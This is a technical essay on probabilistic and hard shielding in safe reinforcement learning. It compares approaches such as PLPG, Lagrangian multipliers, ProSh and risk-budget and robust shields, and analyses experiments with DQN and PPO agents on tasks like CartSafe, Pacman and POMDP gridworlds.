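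The "safety only" agent provides further evidence. With perfect sensors, a loss based on $\pi^+$ would have been zero for this agent in Stars and Car Racing, and it would have behaved like plain PPO. It had far fewer violations than plain PPO, so Yang and colleagues must have used a loss based on the base policy, at least for this agent. The simplest explanation is that PLPG used the same loss. Both groups have published their code, and the line that computes the loss would settle the question.

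The other explanation is chance. If the safety term did nothing with perfect sensors, the five values of α would amount to five repeats of the same experiment, and Yang and colleagues would have reported the luckiest. The ε-VSRL results give a rough idea of the scatter. In Car Racing 1, its violations vary irregularly across eight values of ε, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The drop from 0.58 to 0.21 is nearly three times that, so chance would have to produce both an unlucky result at $\alpha = 0$ and a lucky one at the chosen value. The drop from 0.32 to 0.17 in Car Racing 2 could easily be chance, as the ε-VSRL results vary even more there.

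Chance is less likely to explain the noisy-sensor results in Car Racing 1, where three values of α all gave violations of 0.18 or 0.19, compared with 0.42 at $\alpha = 0$. A simple experiment could distinguish between the explanations for the perfect-sensor results. If the loss uses $\pi^+$, two agents with a hard shield and the same random seed, one trained with $\alpha = 0$ and the other with $\alpha = 5$, should learn the same policy apart from small numerical differences.

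### Letting the coefficient adjust itself

Choosing α in advance means guessing how much safety a given weight will buy. Lagrangian methods instead ask the designer for a budget, such as at most 10 violations per episode, and adjust the weight during training. Let $J_C$ be the expected cost per episode, where each violation costs 1, and let $d$ be the budget. The aim is to maximize the return $J$ subject to $J_C \le d$. The method turns this into

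$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \lambda\,(J_C(\theta) - d)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch, the program measures the average cost $\hat J_C$ and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(\hat J_C - d)\right)$$

With a budget of 10 violations per episode and a step size $\eta_\lambda$ of 0.02, an average of 25 violations raises $\lambda$ by 0.3, and an average of 5 lowers it by 0.1. $\lambda$ settles only when the agent averages exactly 10 violations per episode, or at zero if the agent stays within the budget without it.

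PPO-Lagrangian applies this to PPO. It trains a second critic to predict costs and replaces the advantage $A$ with $A - \lambda A_C$, where $A_C$ is the advantage measured in costs. Implementations often divide the result by $1 + \lambda$, so that a large $\lambda$ shifts the balance towards safety without making the update larger. PLPG's formula does not include this division.

The multiplier weights costs that occurred in the environment, while α weights the shield's estimate of risk. PPO-Lagrangian therefore has to experience violations before it can learn to avoid them, whereas PLPG's loss can act before the first one. But a cost critic can learn about dangers that the shield's rules leave out, such as a car sliding onto the grass, and raise its cost estimates for the states that lead to them.

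A designer could combine the two ideas by updating α in response to measured violations, but this only works if the term α multiplies can reduce those violations. In Pacman 1, no value of α brought violations below 0.64. With a budget of 0.5, the agent would never meet the budget, so α would keep rising into the range where both safety and return got worse.

In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) tested two adaptive multipliers on six simulated robot tasks, using TD3, the off-policy method for continuous actions. They did not test PPO-Lagrangian. One multiplier was updated in the standard way, and the other by a PID controller, which also responds to the current excess over the budget and how fast that excess is changing. The budget was 10 in four tasks and 5 in the other two, and every method ran with three seeds.

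The multipliers mostly failed to keep safety violations within the allowed level. The PID version on HalfCheetah, where a simulated runner must obey a speed limit, was the only one of the 12 combinations of method and task that worked about as well as the new method. In the two tasks where the agent must reach a goal past hazards, both versions far exceeded the allowed level. The comparison used the default settings of a standard software library, so more careful tuning might have helped.

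ProSh has no global safety coefficient. It gives the agent a running budget and a cost critic that estimates the lowest cost achievable after each action. If the agent's planned actions would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in the safest known action just often enough to bring the expected cost down to the budget. For example, if the plan would cost 8, the safest action would cost 2 and the budget is 5, the shield takes the safest action half the time (ignoring discounting). The weight on safety therefore varies from state to state, and the program calculates it instead of learning it.

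ProSh stayed within the budget throughout on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and it did so on the two circling tasks after a brief early period. On the two goal tasks, it was within the budget on average but not in every run, and it earned somewhat less reward than the less safe on-policy methods. Its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma_c)$, where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of only 0.1 allows an excess of 20, more than any of the budgets in the experiments.

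Neither they nor Yang and colleagues compare a tuned α with a Lagrange multiplier on the same task. The results for fixed coefficients and for multipliers come from different environments, learners and definitions of cost, so they don't show which approach is safer for a shielded PPO agent.

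## How safe is an agent whose shield only knows probabilities?

A probabilistic shield never makes the next action less safe by its own estimate, but that doesn't limit the probability of a violation over a whole episode. Small risks add up, and an action that is safe now can lead to a dangerous state. To limit the overall risk, a shield has to track how much risk the agent has already taken, and it needs either a model of the environment or a learned estimate of future risk.

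### From one step to a whole episode

Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is at least as safe as its base policy in every state. The proof can be very short. Draw an action from the base policy $\pi$ and let $C$ be the probability that this action is safe, so that the average of $C$ is $P_\pi(\text{safe}|s)$. The shield multiplies each action's probability by $C/\mathbb{E}[C]$, which gives

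$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C^2]}{\mathbb{E}[C]} = \mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\text{Var}(C)}{\mathbb{E}[C]}$$

A variance is never negative, so the shielded policy is never less safe than the base policy. In the simplified car example, the average is 0.64 and the variance is 0.13, so the shield adds 0.13 / 0.64 ≈ 0.20, which brings the result to 0.84. The argument works for any base policy, including those of PPO and a Q-learner.

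A limit on the risk of each step does not show how risk accumulates over many steps. If each step has a 1% risk of a violation and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. Keeping the risk of the whole 100-step episode at 1% would require a risk of about 0.01% per step.

A shield that makes each step safer can still make the whole episode more dangerous. Suppose one action is certainly safe now but leads to a state where every action is safe with probability 0.5. A second action is safe with probability 0.9 and then ends the episode. A base policy that picks each action half the time completes the episode safely with probability 0.70. The shield shifts some probability to the first action, which raises the probability that the first step is safe from 0.950 to 0.953 but lowers the probability that the whole episode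 is safe to 0.689.

### Looking more steps ahead

A logic program that covers several future steps would catch this kind of trap. Yang and colleagues tried this in Pacman, with shields that look one to four steps ahead. A longer horizon needs more sensors, because ghosts further away matter. It also needs a larger circuit, the compiled program that the computer evaluates to get the probabilities.

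| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Seconds to compile | Seconds to evaluate | Violations | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | not reported | not reported |

The second step brought the largest improvement, and the third reduced violations further with almost no change in the agent's return. Compilation happens only once, so the main obstacle is evaluation time. If each of the 600,000 training steps needed one evaluation, evaluating a two-step shield would take about 13 hours in total, a three-step shield four and a half days, and a four-step shield more than six months.

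These agents used PLPG, which builds on PPO. The extra computation comes from the logic program, so a Q-learner with the same shield would need it too. A longer horizon also doesn't turn the per-step result into a bound on violations, since even a three-step shield only reweights the next action.

### Learning the safety of longer behaviours

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* replaces the larger program with a learned estimate. An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as driving to the next intersection on the left. The agent follows each option until it ends, then picks another. The method defines an option's safety as the expected product of its per-step safety probabilities, so an option with four steps, each safe with probability 0.99, has a safety of about 0.96.

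A safety critic learns this number in much the same way as a Q-learner learns action values. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ during option $o$, its target is

$$y = P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\big[e(s') + (1-e(s'))\,\hat P(\text{safe}|s',o)\big]$$

where $e(s')$ is the probability that the option ends in $s'$ and $\hat P$ is the critic's current estimate. If this step is safe with probability 0.9, the option is certain to continue, and the critic rates the rest of it at 0.8, the target is 0.72. The one-step shield has already computed $P(\text{safe}|s,a)$, so the target requires no further logical inference. The shield then reweights the options by their estimated safety with the same formula that it would use for actions.

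The experiments used PPO in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent has to reach a goal, but in half of the episodes it is school time and pedestrians block the shortest route. The larger of two maps also has a forbidden military zone. On the smaller map, the agent has inertia, meaning it repeats its previous move with probability 0.3. Each result is an average over ten seeds.

On the smaller map, option shielding had 75% fewer violations than PPO with a one-step logic shield when the critic learned alongside the policy, and 98% fewer with a pretrained critic. Inertia is a likely reason for the size of this gap, because the one-step shield reacts only when a pedestrian is in a neighbouring cell, and by then an attempt to turn may fail. On the larger map, the one-step shield also had few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. Option shielding solved the task with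 83% fewer violations than a Lagrangian method that used the same options, and with a pretrained critic it had almost none.

The figures for pretrained critics presumably leave out any violations that occurred while the pretraining data was being collected. The researchers also assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, and designed the four options by hand.

The accompanying theorem shows that if every option ends within $N$ steps, the critic's equation for option safety has exactly one solution, and $N$ rounds of exact updates reach it. The high-level policy doesn't affect that solution, so the critic can use data from any learner. The theorem doesn't bound violations, and the agent can still pick an option with a low safety estimate. The estimate also ignores what happens after the option ends, so an option that ends safely at an intersection with no safe way out gets a high rating.

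### Threshold shields

A shield with a model of the environment can calculate risk with no fixed horizon. Let $\beta(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. The risk of an action is the average of $\beta$ over the states it might lead to. A threshold shield blocks an action if this risk is too high.

The threshold can be a fixed number, or it can depend on the safest action available. Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed a relative threshold in 2020. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the shield allows an action only if $\delta$ times its risk is at most $\beta(s)$, the risk of the safest action in state $s$. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The shield then allows every action if the safest one has a risk of 0.5, but it blocks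 every action with any risk when a risk-free action is available.

The larger problem is that an action's risk is calculated here as if the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the agent passes through three states, and the last one causes an accident with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. In each of the first two, the agent can move safely to the next state or take a risky action, which causes an accident with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the same next state. If the designer wants an overall risk of at most 0.2, one risky action keeps the total within that limit, at 0.19, but two raise it to 0.271.

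A threshold shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows both risky actions, because each has a risk of 0.19 when the shield evaluates it, compared with 0.1 for the safest alternative. A shield with a fixed threshold of 0.2 would also allow both. With ten such states in a row instead of two, either shield would allow all ten risky actions, and the total risk would be 69%.

The second risky action is acceptable only if the agent skipped the first, so the shield has to take the past into account, but threshold shields use only the current state. Heck and colleagues prove that for every $\delta$ and every overall limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which such a shield allows behaviour that no safe policy could produce. This is true whichever learner produced the policy.

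### Why a safe shield has to block some safe policies

If the agent must never break a rule, a shield can enforce that rule without blocking any safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general if the rule allows some risk. In their example, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and one that is certain to cause an accident, and the overall probability of an accident is limited to 0.5.

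A policy that causes an accident in only one of the two rooms has a risk of 0.5, so it is safe by this standard. A policy that causes one in both has a risk of 1, so it is unsafe. When the agent chooses the harmful action in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. Blocking the action can therefore interfere with a safe policy, but allowing it in both rooms lets an unsafe policy through.

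They propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all the paths it didn't take. It adds up the extra risk along the path so far and intervenes when the total exceeds the allowance. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let unsafe ones through. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths, so it is always safe, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions.

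A third type is safe and as permissive as possible, meaning that allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the example with two rooms, it could permit the harmful action in the first room only. There are usually many such shields, so someone has to choose which policies to favour. Heck and colleagues approach one gradually, going through recorded choices and permitting each only if the whole shield stays safe. The shield can also grow between episodes while the agent runs, but changing it during an episode can let an unsafe policy through, even if each version of the shield is safe. The safety guarantee covers every possible policy, so it doesn't depend on the learner. The main drawback is that a permissive shield may need a very large number of recorded choices.

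### Adding a risk budget to the state

The problem in the two rooms disappears if the agent has to declare in advance how it will divide its risk between them. This is the idea of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The designer sets a limit $p$ on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and the method works as follows:

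1. Calculate $\beta(s)$ for every state, or a number slightly above it. Unsafe states have $\beta = 1$.
2. Add a budget $q$ to the state. It starts at $p$.
3. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mix of two, and also a budget $v(s')$ for each state that might come next.
4. The shield permits only choices that meet two conditions. No next state may have a budget below its own $\beta(s')$, and the average of the next budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, may not exceed $q$.
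5. The environment moves to some state $s'$, and the agent continues with the budget $v(s')$.

The first condition ensures that the agent always has enough budget to continue. Together, the two conditions also keep the probability of entering an unsafe state at or below $p$. The expected budget never rises, so it stays at or below $p$. An agent that has entered an unsafe state has a budget of 1, and no budget is negative, so the probability of having entered one can't exceed the expected budget.

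Suppose the agent takes the first risky action in the three-state example, where the limit is 0.2. An accident has probability 0.1 and uses a budget of 1, so the next state's budget can be at most $(0.2 - 0.1)/0.9 \approx 0.111$. The second risky action needs a budget of 0.19, so the shield doesn't let the agent take it with certainty. The agent can still choose it at random with a probability of about 12%, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.2. If the agent goes straight on in the first state, it keeps its full budget of 0.2 and can take the second risky action with certainty. The budget therefore gives the shield information about the past that a threshold shield lacks.

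The result is an ordinary decision problem in which every policy is safe, including an untrained one. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy in this enlarged problem is also the best safe policy in the original one. If $\beta$ is slightly too high, the loss of reward shrinks to zero as the estimate improves, provided some policy has a risk strictly below $p$. The budget also matters for optimality, because the reward is discounted and the risk isn't, so the best safe policy in the original problem may need to depend on the history.

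Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, but the safety guarantee comes from the permitted choices and doesn't depend on the learner. The method requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety, but other parts of the environment can stay unknown, such as the positions of the coins in their Pacman task. Choosing budgets makes the state and action spaces larger, which can slow learning. Because the budgets are continuous, tabular Q-learning would need to divide them into steps.

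The experiments covered six tasks, with limits between 0.1% and 5% on the probability of a violation. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six and got close to the maximum reward in the four gridworlds with a goal. In two of these, the unshielded agent quickly learned to go straight up past lava, while the shielded one took much longer to find a safe detour. PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization, another method that learns from costs, also learned to stay within the limits but earned little reward. This comparison favours the shield, because it was given the transition probabilities, while the other two methods had to learn about risk from experience.

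### ProSh replaces the model with a critic

ProSh also works with a budget, but it uses a cost critic in place of $\beta$, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities. The "safest known action" that its shield mixes in comes from a backup policy, which ProSh trains to minimize future costs. The main policy proposes a random mix of up to two actions and attaches a budget to each. The shield raises any of these budgets that is below the critic's estimate of that action's minimum cost, and then checks the average. If the current budget is too small even for the backup action, the shield takes that action with certainty.

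In the method with known probabilities, the agent decides how to divide its budget between the possible next states. ProSh adjusts the budget by a fixed rule instead. If the new state has a higher estimated minimum cost than the critic expected, the budget rises by the difference. This fixed rule is probably why Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that ProSh preserves the best policy only in deterministic environments, where each action leads to only one next state. For random environments, they suggest learning which next states are worth the risk.

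The guarantee limits the expected discounted cost, which is different from limiting the probability of a violation. For example, if we ignore discounting, an agent with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the other has an average cost of 10, so it meets a budget of 10.

The guarantee also weakens as the critic's error grows. For an error of 0.1 and a cost discount factor of 0.99, the bound given earlier allows an excess of 20, and two other versions in the paper allow 19.8 and 10.2. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so under the first bound an error of 0.5 leaves no guarantee. An untrained critic could easily be that wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good results early in training, which are evidence about these particular tasks.

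The experiments used TD3, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that PPO or another policy-gradient method could update the main policy. The bound has no term for the learner, but the learner can still affect safety by influencing the data the critic learns from. ProSh compensates by handing control to the backup policy partway through some episodes, which gives the critic more data on safe behaviour.

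ProSh's closest competitor on safety was PPO-Saute, which adds the remaining budget to the state and reshapes the reward. On Hopper, PPO-Saute was safe too and earned the highest reward of all the methods. On the two circling tasks, it was safe but earned less than ProSh. On the two goal tasks, it was the only fully safe method but earned almost nothing. ProSh therefore balanced safety and reward better on most tasks.

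### When the model itself is uncertain

Another way to deal with unknown probabilities is to estimate them from samples and build the risk-budget shield from the estimates. However, rare events may be missing from the samples. If an action causes no accident in 100 trials, its estimated risk is 0, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. After 10,000 trials without an accident, the upper limit is 0.04%.

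*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds the shield from the intervals instead of the estimates. The shield calculates $\beta$ for the worst-case transition probabilities within the intervals, and the average of the next budgets has to stay within the current budget for all transition probabilities the intervals allow. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that the shield permits is safe in the real environment.

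The shield relies on all the intervals being right at once, so each has to be wider than usual. With 1,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, the upper limit after 100 trials without an accident rises from 3.6% to about 10%. Samples alone also can't prove that a transition is impossible. The method therefore assumes that either the designer knows which transitions can occur or every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability.

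The 95% confidence applies to the data collection as a whole. In up to 5% of cases, the sample is misleading enough that some interval doesn't contain the true value, and the guarantee then doesn't apply to any episode. Otherwise, it applies throughout training and deployment. The agents trained with PPO, but the guarantee is the same for any learner that stays within the permitted choices, as with the original risk-budget shield.

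Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields on media streaming, a gridworld with bombs, and Pacman, each in two versions, using 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With small or moderate samples, shields built from plain estimates of the probabilities often failed to meet the safety limit, even though their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the limit at every sample size where one existed. With few samples they made the agents overly cautious, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were at first so wide that no robust shield could satisfy the limit. As the samples grew, the agents' rewards approached those earned with a shield built from the true probabilities.

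Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three seeds. An agent that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes would complete 15 without a violation 46% of the time, so it is easier to detect a bad shield this way than to confirm a good one. The samples also came from a simulator that let the researchers try any action in any state. Without one, someone would have to try the dangerous actions for real, unless existing records already cover them.

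## What happens when shielded DQN and shielded PPO are run on the same task?

CartSafe is the only experiment that has put a probabilistic shield on both DQN and PPO and left them a real choice of actions. The shield made PPO almost perfectly safe and made no clear difference to DQN. This doesn't show that shields work better with PPO, because the DQN agents were already fairly safe without a shield, and a probabilistic shield can barely change a policy that nearly always picks the same action. Hard shields don't have this weakness, and experiments with them found benefits for both learners.

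### The CartSafe experiment

CartSafe is Chatterji and Acar's adaptation of CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right at each step. The agent earns 1 point per step if the pole is within 15 degrees of vertical and loses 1 otherwise. An episode ends after 200 steps, or earlier if the cart leaves the screen. The safety rule forbids the cart from entering the outer quarter of the track on each side.

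The shield enforces this rule softly. In the middle half of the track, it treats both actions as certainly safe. In the forbidden zones, it treats pushing back towards the centre as safe with probability 1 and pushing further out as safe with probability $1-x$, where $x$ is the cart's distance from the centre as a share of the distance to the edge of the screen. That second probability falls from 0.5 at the start of the zone to 0 at the edge of the screen. Chatterji and Acar could have made the shield hard by leaving $x$ out of the rule, but they wanted to test soft constraints.

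Each agent trained for 500 episodes and was evaluated every 10. One of the four PPO agents had no shield, and the other three had a shield and a safety coefficient $\alpha$ of 0.5, 1 or 2. The 12 DQN agents covered every combination of three settings: on-policy or off-policy targets, ε-greedy or softmax action selection, and no shield or a shield with $\alpha = 1$ or $\alpha = 5$. Every agent ran with five random seeds according to the text, but with three according to the caption of the DQN results.

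The main results were:

- **Safety of PPO:** Plain PPO ended with a safety score of about 0.88. All three shielded PPO agents had nearly perfect scores within 10 episodes.
- **Safety of DQN:** Scores were mostly above 0.9 with or without a shield, and changed little after the first 100 episodes. The off-policy softmax agents were slightly safer than the rest.
- **Reward:** The ε-greedy DQN agents levelled off at a reward of about 100, and no PPO agent earned as much as the DQN agents. Plain PPO earned more than shielded PPO, but its results varied more.
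- **Speed:** With ε-greedy choice, on-policy DQN reached a reward of about 50 within 100 episodes, and off-policy DQN needed about 200.
- **Safety coefficient:** Changing $\alpha$ made no significant difference for either learner.

A reward of 100 is half the maximum. An agent that lasts all 200 steps earns 100 by keeping the pole upright for 150 of them, since $150 - 50 = 100$. PPO also hadn't finished learning after 500 episodes, so its lower reward may reflect slower learning rather than a worse final policy.

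### What the safety score measures

Chatterji and Acar computed the safety score by applying the shield's own rule at each step and averaging over the episode. The score doesn't measure how often the cart enters the forbidden zone. A step with the cart deep inside the zone gets a perfect score if the agent is certain to push the cart back towards the centre.

A score of 0.9 is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Suppose an unshielded agent spends 30% of its time just inside the forbidden zone and pushes in both directions equally often. It scores 0.75 on those steps and 1 on the others, for an average of 0.925. If plain PPO also pushed in both directions equally often inside the zone, its score of 0.88 would mean it spent between about a quarter and a half of its time there, depending on how far in it went.

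The score also leaves little room for a shield to improve on DQN. Suppose a softmax agent spends 10% of its time at the start of the zone, where it pushes outward with probability 0.62. The shield lowers that probability to 0.45, but the score rises only from 0.969 to 0.977. Three or five seeds are too few to detect a difference that small. Over time, the shield should also reduce how often the cart is in the zone, which would raise the score further.

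The shield also does nothing until the cart is already in the forbidden zone. Chatterji and Acar point this out and suggest a rule that checks whether the next step would take the cart into the zone, though they don't expect it to change the agent's behaviour much. One step of warning could be too little for a fast-moving cart, since a single push can't stop it.

### Why the shield may have done so little for DQN

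According to Chatterji and Acar, the difference arises because shielded PPO gets safety information from both the safety penalty and the shielded policy gradient, while shielded DQN gets it only from the penalty.

This explanation is incomplete. In their framework, every agent draws its actions from the shielded policy $\pi^+$, whichever algorithm trains it. The shield should therefore make a Q-learner safer even if the penalty does nothing. And if the penalty were DQN's only source of safety information, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 should have had some effect. (With ε-greedy choice, it may have had none because the penalty then has no gradient.)

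A better explanation for the ε-greedy agents is that a probabilistic shield has little effect on a confident policy. The shield multiplies the odds of an outward push against an inward push by the outward push's safety probability. If that safety probability is 0.5, an agent that would push outward 50% of the time does so 33% of the time, but one that would push outward 99% of the time still does so 98% of the time. The next table gives the probability of an outward push after shielding, calculated from the shield's formula.

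| Base probability of an outward push | After the shield, at the start of the zone | After the shield, halfway through the zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row matters most because Chatterji and Acar paired ε-greedy exploration with purely greedy behaviour in evaluation. A greedy policy gives one action a probability of 1. If the shield receives that policy, it returns it unchanged unless that action is certain to be unsafe, which in CartSafe happens only at the very edge of the screen. Anywhere else, the shield would have no direct effect in any evaluation of an ε-greedy agent.

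The result would be very different if the program turned the Q-values into softmax probabilities, applied the shield and then took the most probable action. With a temperature of 1, the agent would push outward at the start of the zone only if that action's estimate was higher by more than $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Halfway through the zone, the gap would have to be more than 1.39. One push probably changes the return by less than that, so the shield would nearly always prevent the agent from pushing outward. The lack of any visible effect suggests that the program doesn't work this way.

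This doesn't explain the softmax agents, whose policies stay spread out. For them, the high scores without a shield are the more likely reason. They are also the only DQN agents whose penalty has a gradient, which might be why the off-policy softmax agents were slightly safer. But the on-policy softmax agents had the same penalty and were no safer, and with so few seeds, one of four groups could easily look safer by chance.

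### Why the penalty may work better in PPO

The penalty can also change PPO's behaviour more than a Q-learner's. If both pushes bring the same return, the penalty makes each PPO update lower the logit of the riskier push and raise that of the safer one. Only the entropy bonus counteracts this, and its weight was just 0.01, so the probability of the riskier push keeps falling towards zero, and $\alpha$ mainly determines how fast.

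In a Q-learner that chooses actions by softmax, the squared error stops this change partway. In the earlier two-action example, the agent still takes the riskier action 27% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and 12% with $\alpha = 5$.

This would explain why PPO became almost perfectly safe and why its results were so similar for all three values of $\alpha$. It probably doesn't account for all of the early improvement. Ten episodes contain at most 2,000 steps, so PPO fills its 400-step buffer at most five times and makes at most 50 passes over the data. An untrained PPO policy is usually close to uniform, and a probabilistic shield has a strong direct effect on such a policy.

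### The differences in reward and speed

The hyperparameters may also have favoured DQN. Chatterji and Acar tuned them by hand, and only minimally. PPO made 10 passes over each batch before discarding it. DQN drew batches of 128 transitions from a buffer of 10,000, so if it trained after every step, as is common, it used each transition about 128 times on average. DQN's higher reward after 500 episodes could therefore come from training more on the same data, which is unrelated to the shield.

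The softmax agents earned lower rewards than the ε-greedy ones and varied more between seeds. The temperature of 1 is a likely cause. If the better push has an estimate 0.5 higher than the other, a softmax agent still takes the worse one 38% of the time. The ε-greedy agents explore heavily at first, but at the decay rate used in the experiment, $\varepsilon$ falls to about 0.45 after 100 full-length episodes and about 0.02 by the end of training. They act greedily in evaluation, whereas the softmax agents kept sampling, so the comparison doesn't separate how an agent explores from how it behaves once trained.

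On-policy targets sped up learning for ε-greedy agents generally, so the shield is probably not the reason. A plausible cause is that the maximum in the off-policy target tends to pick estimates that are too high. If two actions are both worth 5 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate averages about 5.56. The on-policy target uses the estimate for one recorded action, so it avoids this bias. For softmax agents, on-policy targets didn't speed up learning but seemed to reduce the variation between seeds.

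### Centipede: identical scores for every shielded agent

Chatterji and Acar also ran both learners on Centipede, the game in which two players repeatedly decide whether to let a shared pot grow. The table shows the average reward in evaluation and the safety score over the last 50 training episodes, with standard deviations for the rewards.

| Learner | Reward without a shield | Safety score without a shield | Reward with a shield | Safety score with a shield |
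|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 42.8 ± 35.8 | 0.83 | 100.5 ± 0 | 1.00 |
| DQN, ε-greedy | 34.7 ± 46.5 | 0.68 | 100.5 ± 0 | 1.00 |
| DQN, softmax | 30.1 ± 38.6 | 0.73 | 100.5 ± 0 | 1.00 |

Every shielded agent got exactly 100.5 because the shield allows only one action, "continue". The pot starts at 1 and grows by 2 with each turn. After 50 rounds of two turns each, it holds 201, and each player gets half. An untrained network with the same shield would earn the same, so the result can't show any difference between PPO and DQN.

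The unshielded agents have something to learn, but it is hard to discover through exploration. If both players choose at random, they both continue with probability 0.25 in each round, so their chance of getting through all 50 rounds is about $10^{-30}$. Stopping early brings a small but reliable reward. The three unshielded averages are too close to rank, since the standard deviations are about as large as the averages.

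The softmax agent's reward was 1.7 in training and 30.1 in evaluation. The two should have been similar if the agent had sampled from the same policy both times, so evaluation probably used a different rule for choosing actions, such as always taking the action with the highest estimated value.

### Five learners with a hard shield

Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested a wider range of learners in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* (2022). A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state directly. It receives observations, such as a noisy position, and several states may fit what it has seen so far.

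The shield keeps track of every state the agent could be in. It allows an action only if, whichever of these states the agent is actually in, it can still avoid all unsafe states with certainty and reach its goal with probability 1. Computing the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the rule only prohibits unsafe states, the model may include transitions that never happen in reality.

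The five learners were DQN, double DQN, PPO, SAC and REINFORCE. Double DQN uses one network to select the next action and another to evaluate it, which reduces the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum of estimated values. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method and doesn't use PPO's clipping. The six tasks were gridworlds. In one, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel.

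The shielded agents never broke the safety rule. In a task called Intercept, the agent has to catch a robot before it leaves through one of two exits. A shield improved all five learners on this task, but DQN and double DQN still struggled to find the best policy. Carr and colleagues suggest that these two may have had too little data to make use of the list of possible states, which every agent in this comparison received as input. The paper shows each learner's results only as curves, so there are no exact figures to compare.

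DQN's weaker results may also have come from its settings. Carr and colleagues took the settings mostly from the examples in a software library and didn't tune them for each learner and task. DQN had one hidden layer of 100 units, PPO had two layers of 200 and 100, and SAC had a larger network with a memory of past observations. The list of settings includes no activation function for DQN's hidden layer. If the layer had none, the network could represent only linear functions of its input. All five learners used a learning rate of 0.03, 30 times the rate in CartSafe. REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps in most tasks, or up to 500,000 steps in total, while the others trained for 100,000 steps.

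The experiment gives stronger evidence that a hard shield can help both families than that one family benefits more. The shield helps partly because it makes rewards easier to find. In a maze called Obstacle, an agent that moves at random without a shield crashes after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it can't crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps.

A DQN in the same maze also shows why a Q-learner may need a shield even after it has learned reasonable values. At one point, the agent doesn't know its exact position. It estimates that going south is worth 784 and that going west, the next best move, is worth 733. Going south can lead to a crash from some of its possible positions, and a crash carries a penalty of 1,000. When the agent knows it is in one of those positions, its estimate for south is −456. A Q-learner averages over the possible positions, so it accepts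 a small chance of a crash in exchange for a higher value from the others. For example, if south were worth 950 from all the other positions, a 12% chance of being in a dangerous one would give an average of about 780. The shield blocks the move because it uses the worst case instead of the average.

The benefit of shielding depended on the task. In Evade, where the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it, the shield rarely blocked an action, and REINFORCE improved only slightly. A random agent reached the door about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it, so rewards were rare either way. In the rover task, a shield lowered the reward when episodes were very short. The unshielded rover often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded one turned back to recharge.

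A hard shield overrides an agent's choice however confident the agent is, so it works just as well on a greedy DQN as on a PPO agent that samples its actions. That could explain why DQN benefited here but not in CartSafe. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues described earlier, hard shields kept both DQN and PPO safe, which supports this.

### On-policy and off-policy masking in a strategy game

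A study of the strategy game µRTS sounds like a direct comparison of the two families. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls itself a comparison of on-policy and off-policy algorithms, but all three of its algorithms are policy-gradient methods, and none is a Q-learner. They all collect data with the masked policy and differ in which policy they train:

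- The on-policy algorithm trains the masked policy $\pi^+$, using the correct gradient for it.
- The off-policy algorithm trains the base policy $\pi$ and reweights the data to correct for the mask.
- The composite algorithm trains the masked policy and also lowers the base policy's probability of choosing invalid actions.

The study recommends the off-policy algorithm for most tasks and the composite one for more complex tasks. It aims to train agents that can later act without the mask, so a good result in this study is not the same as good performance under a shield.

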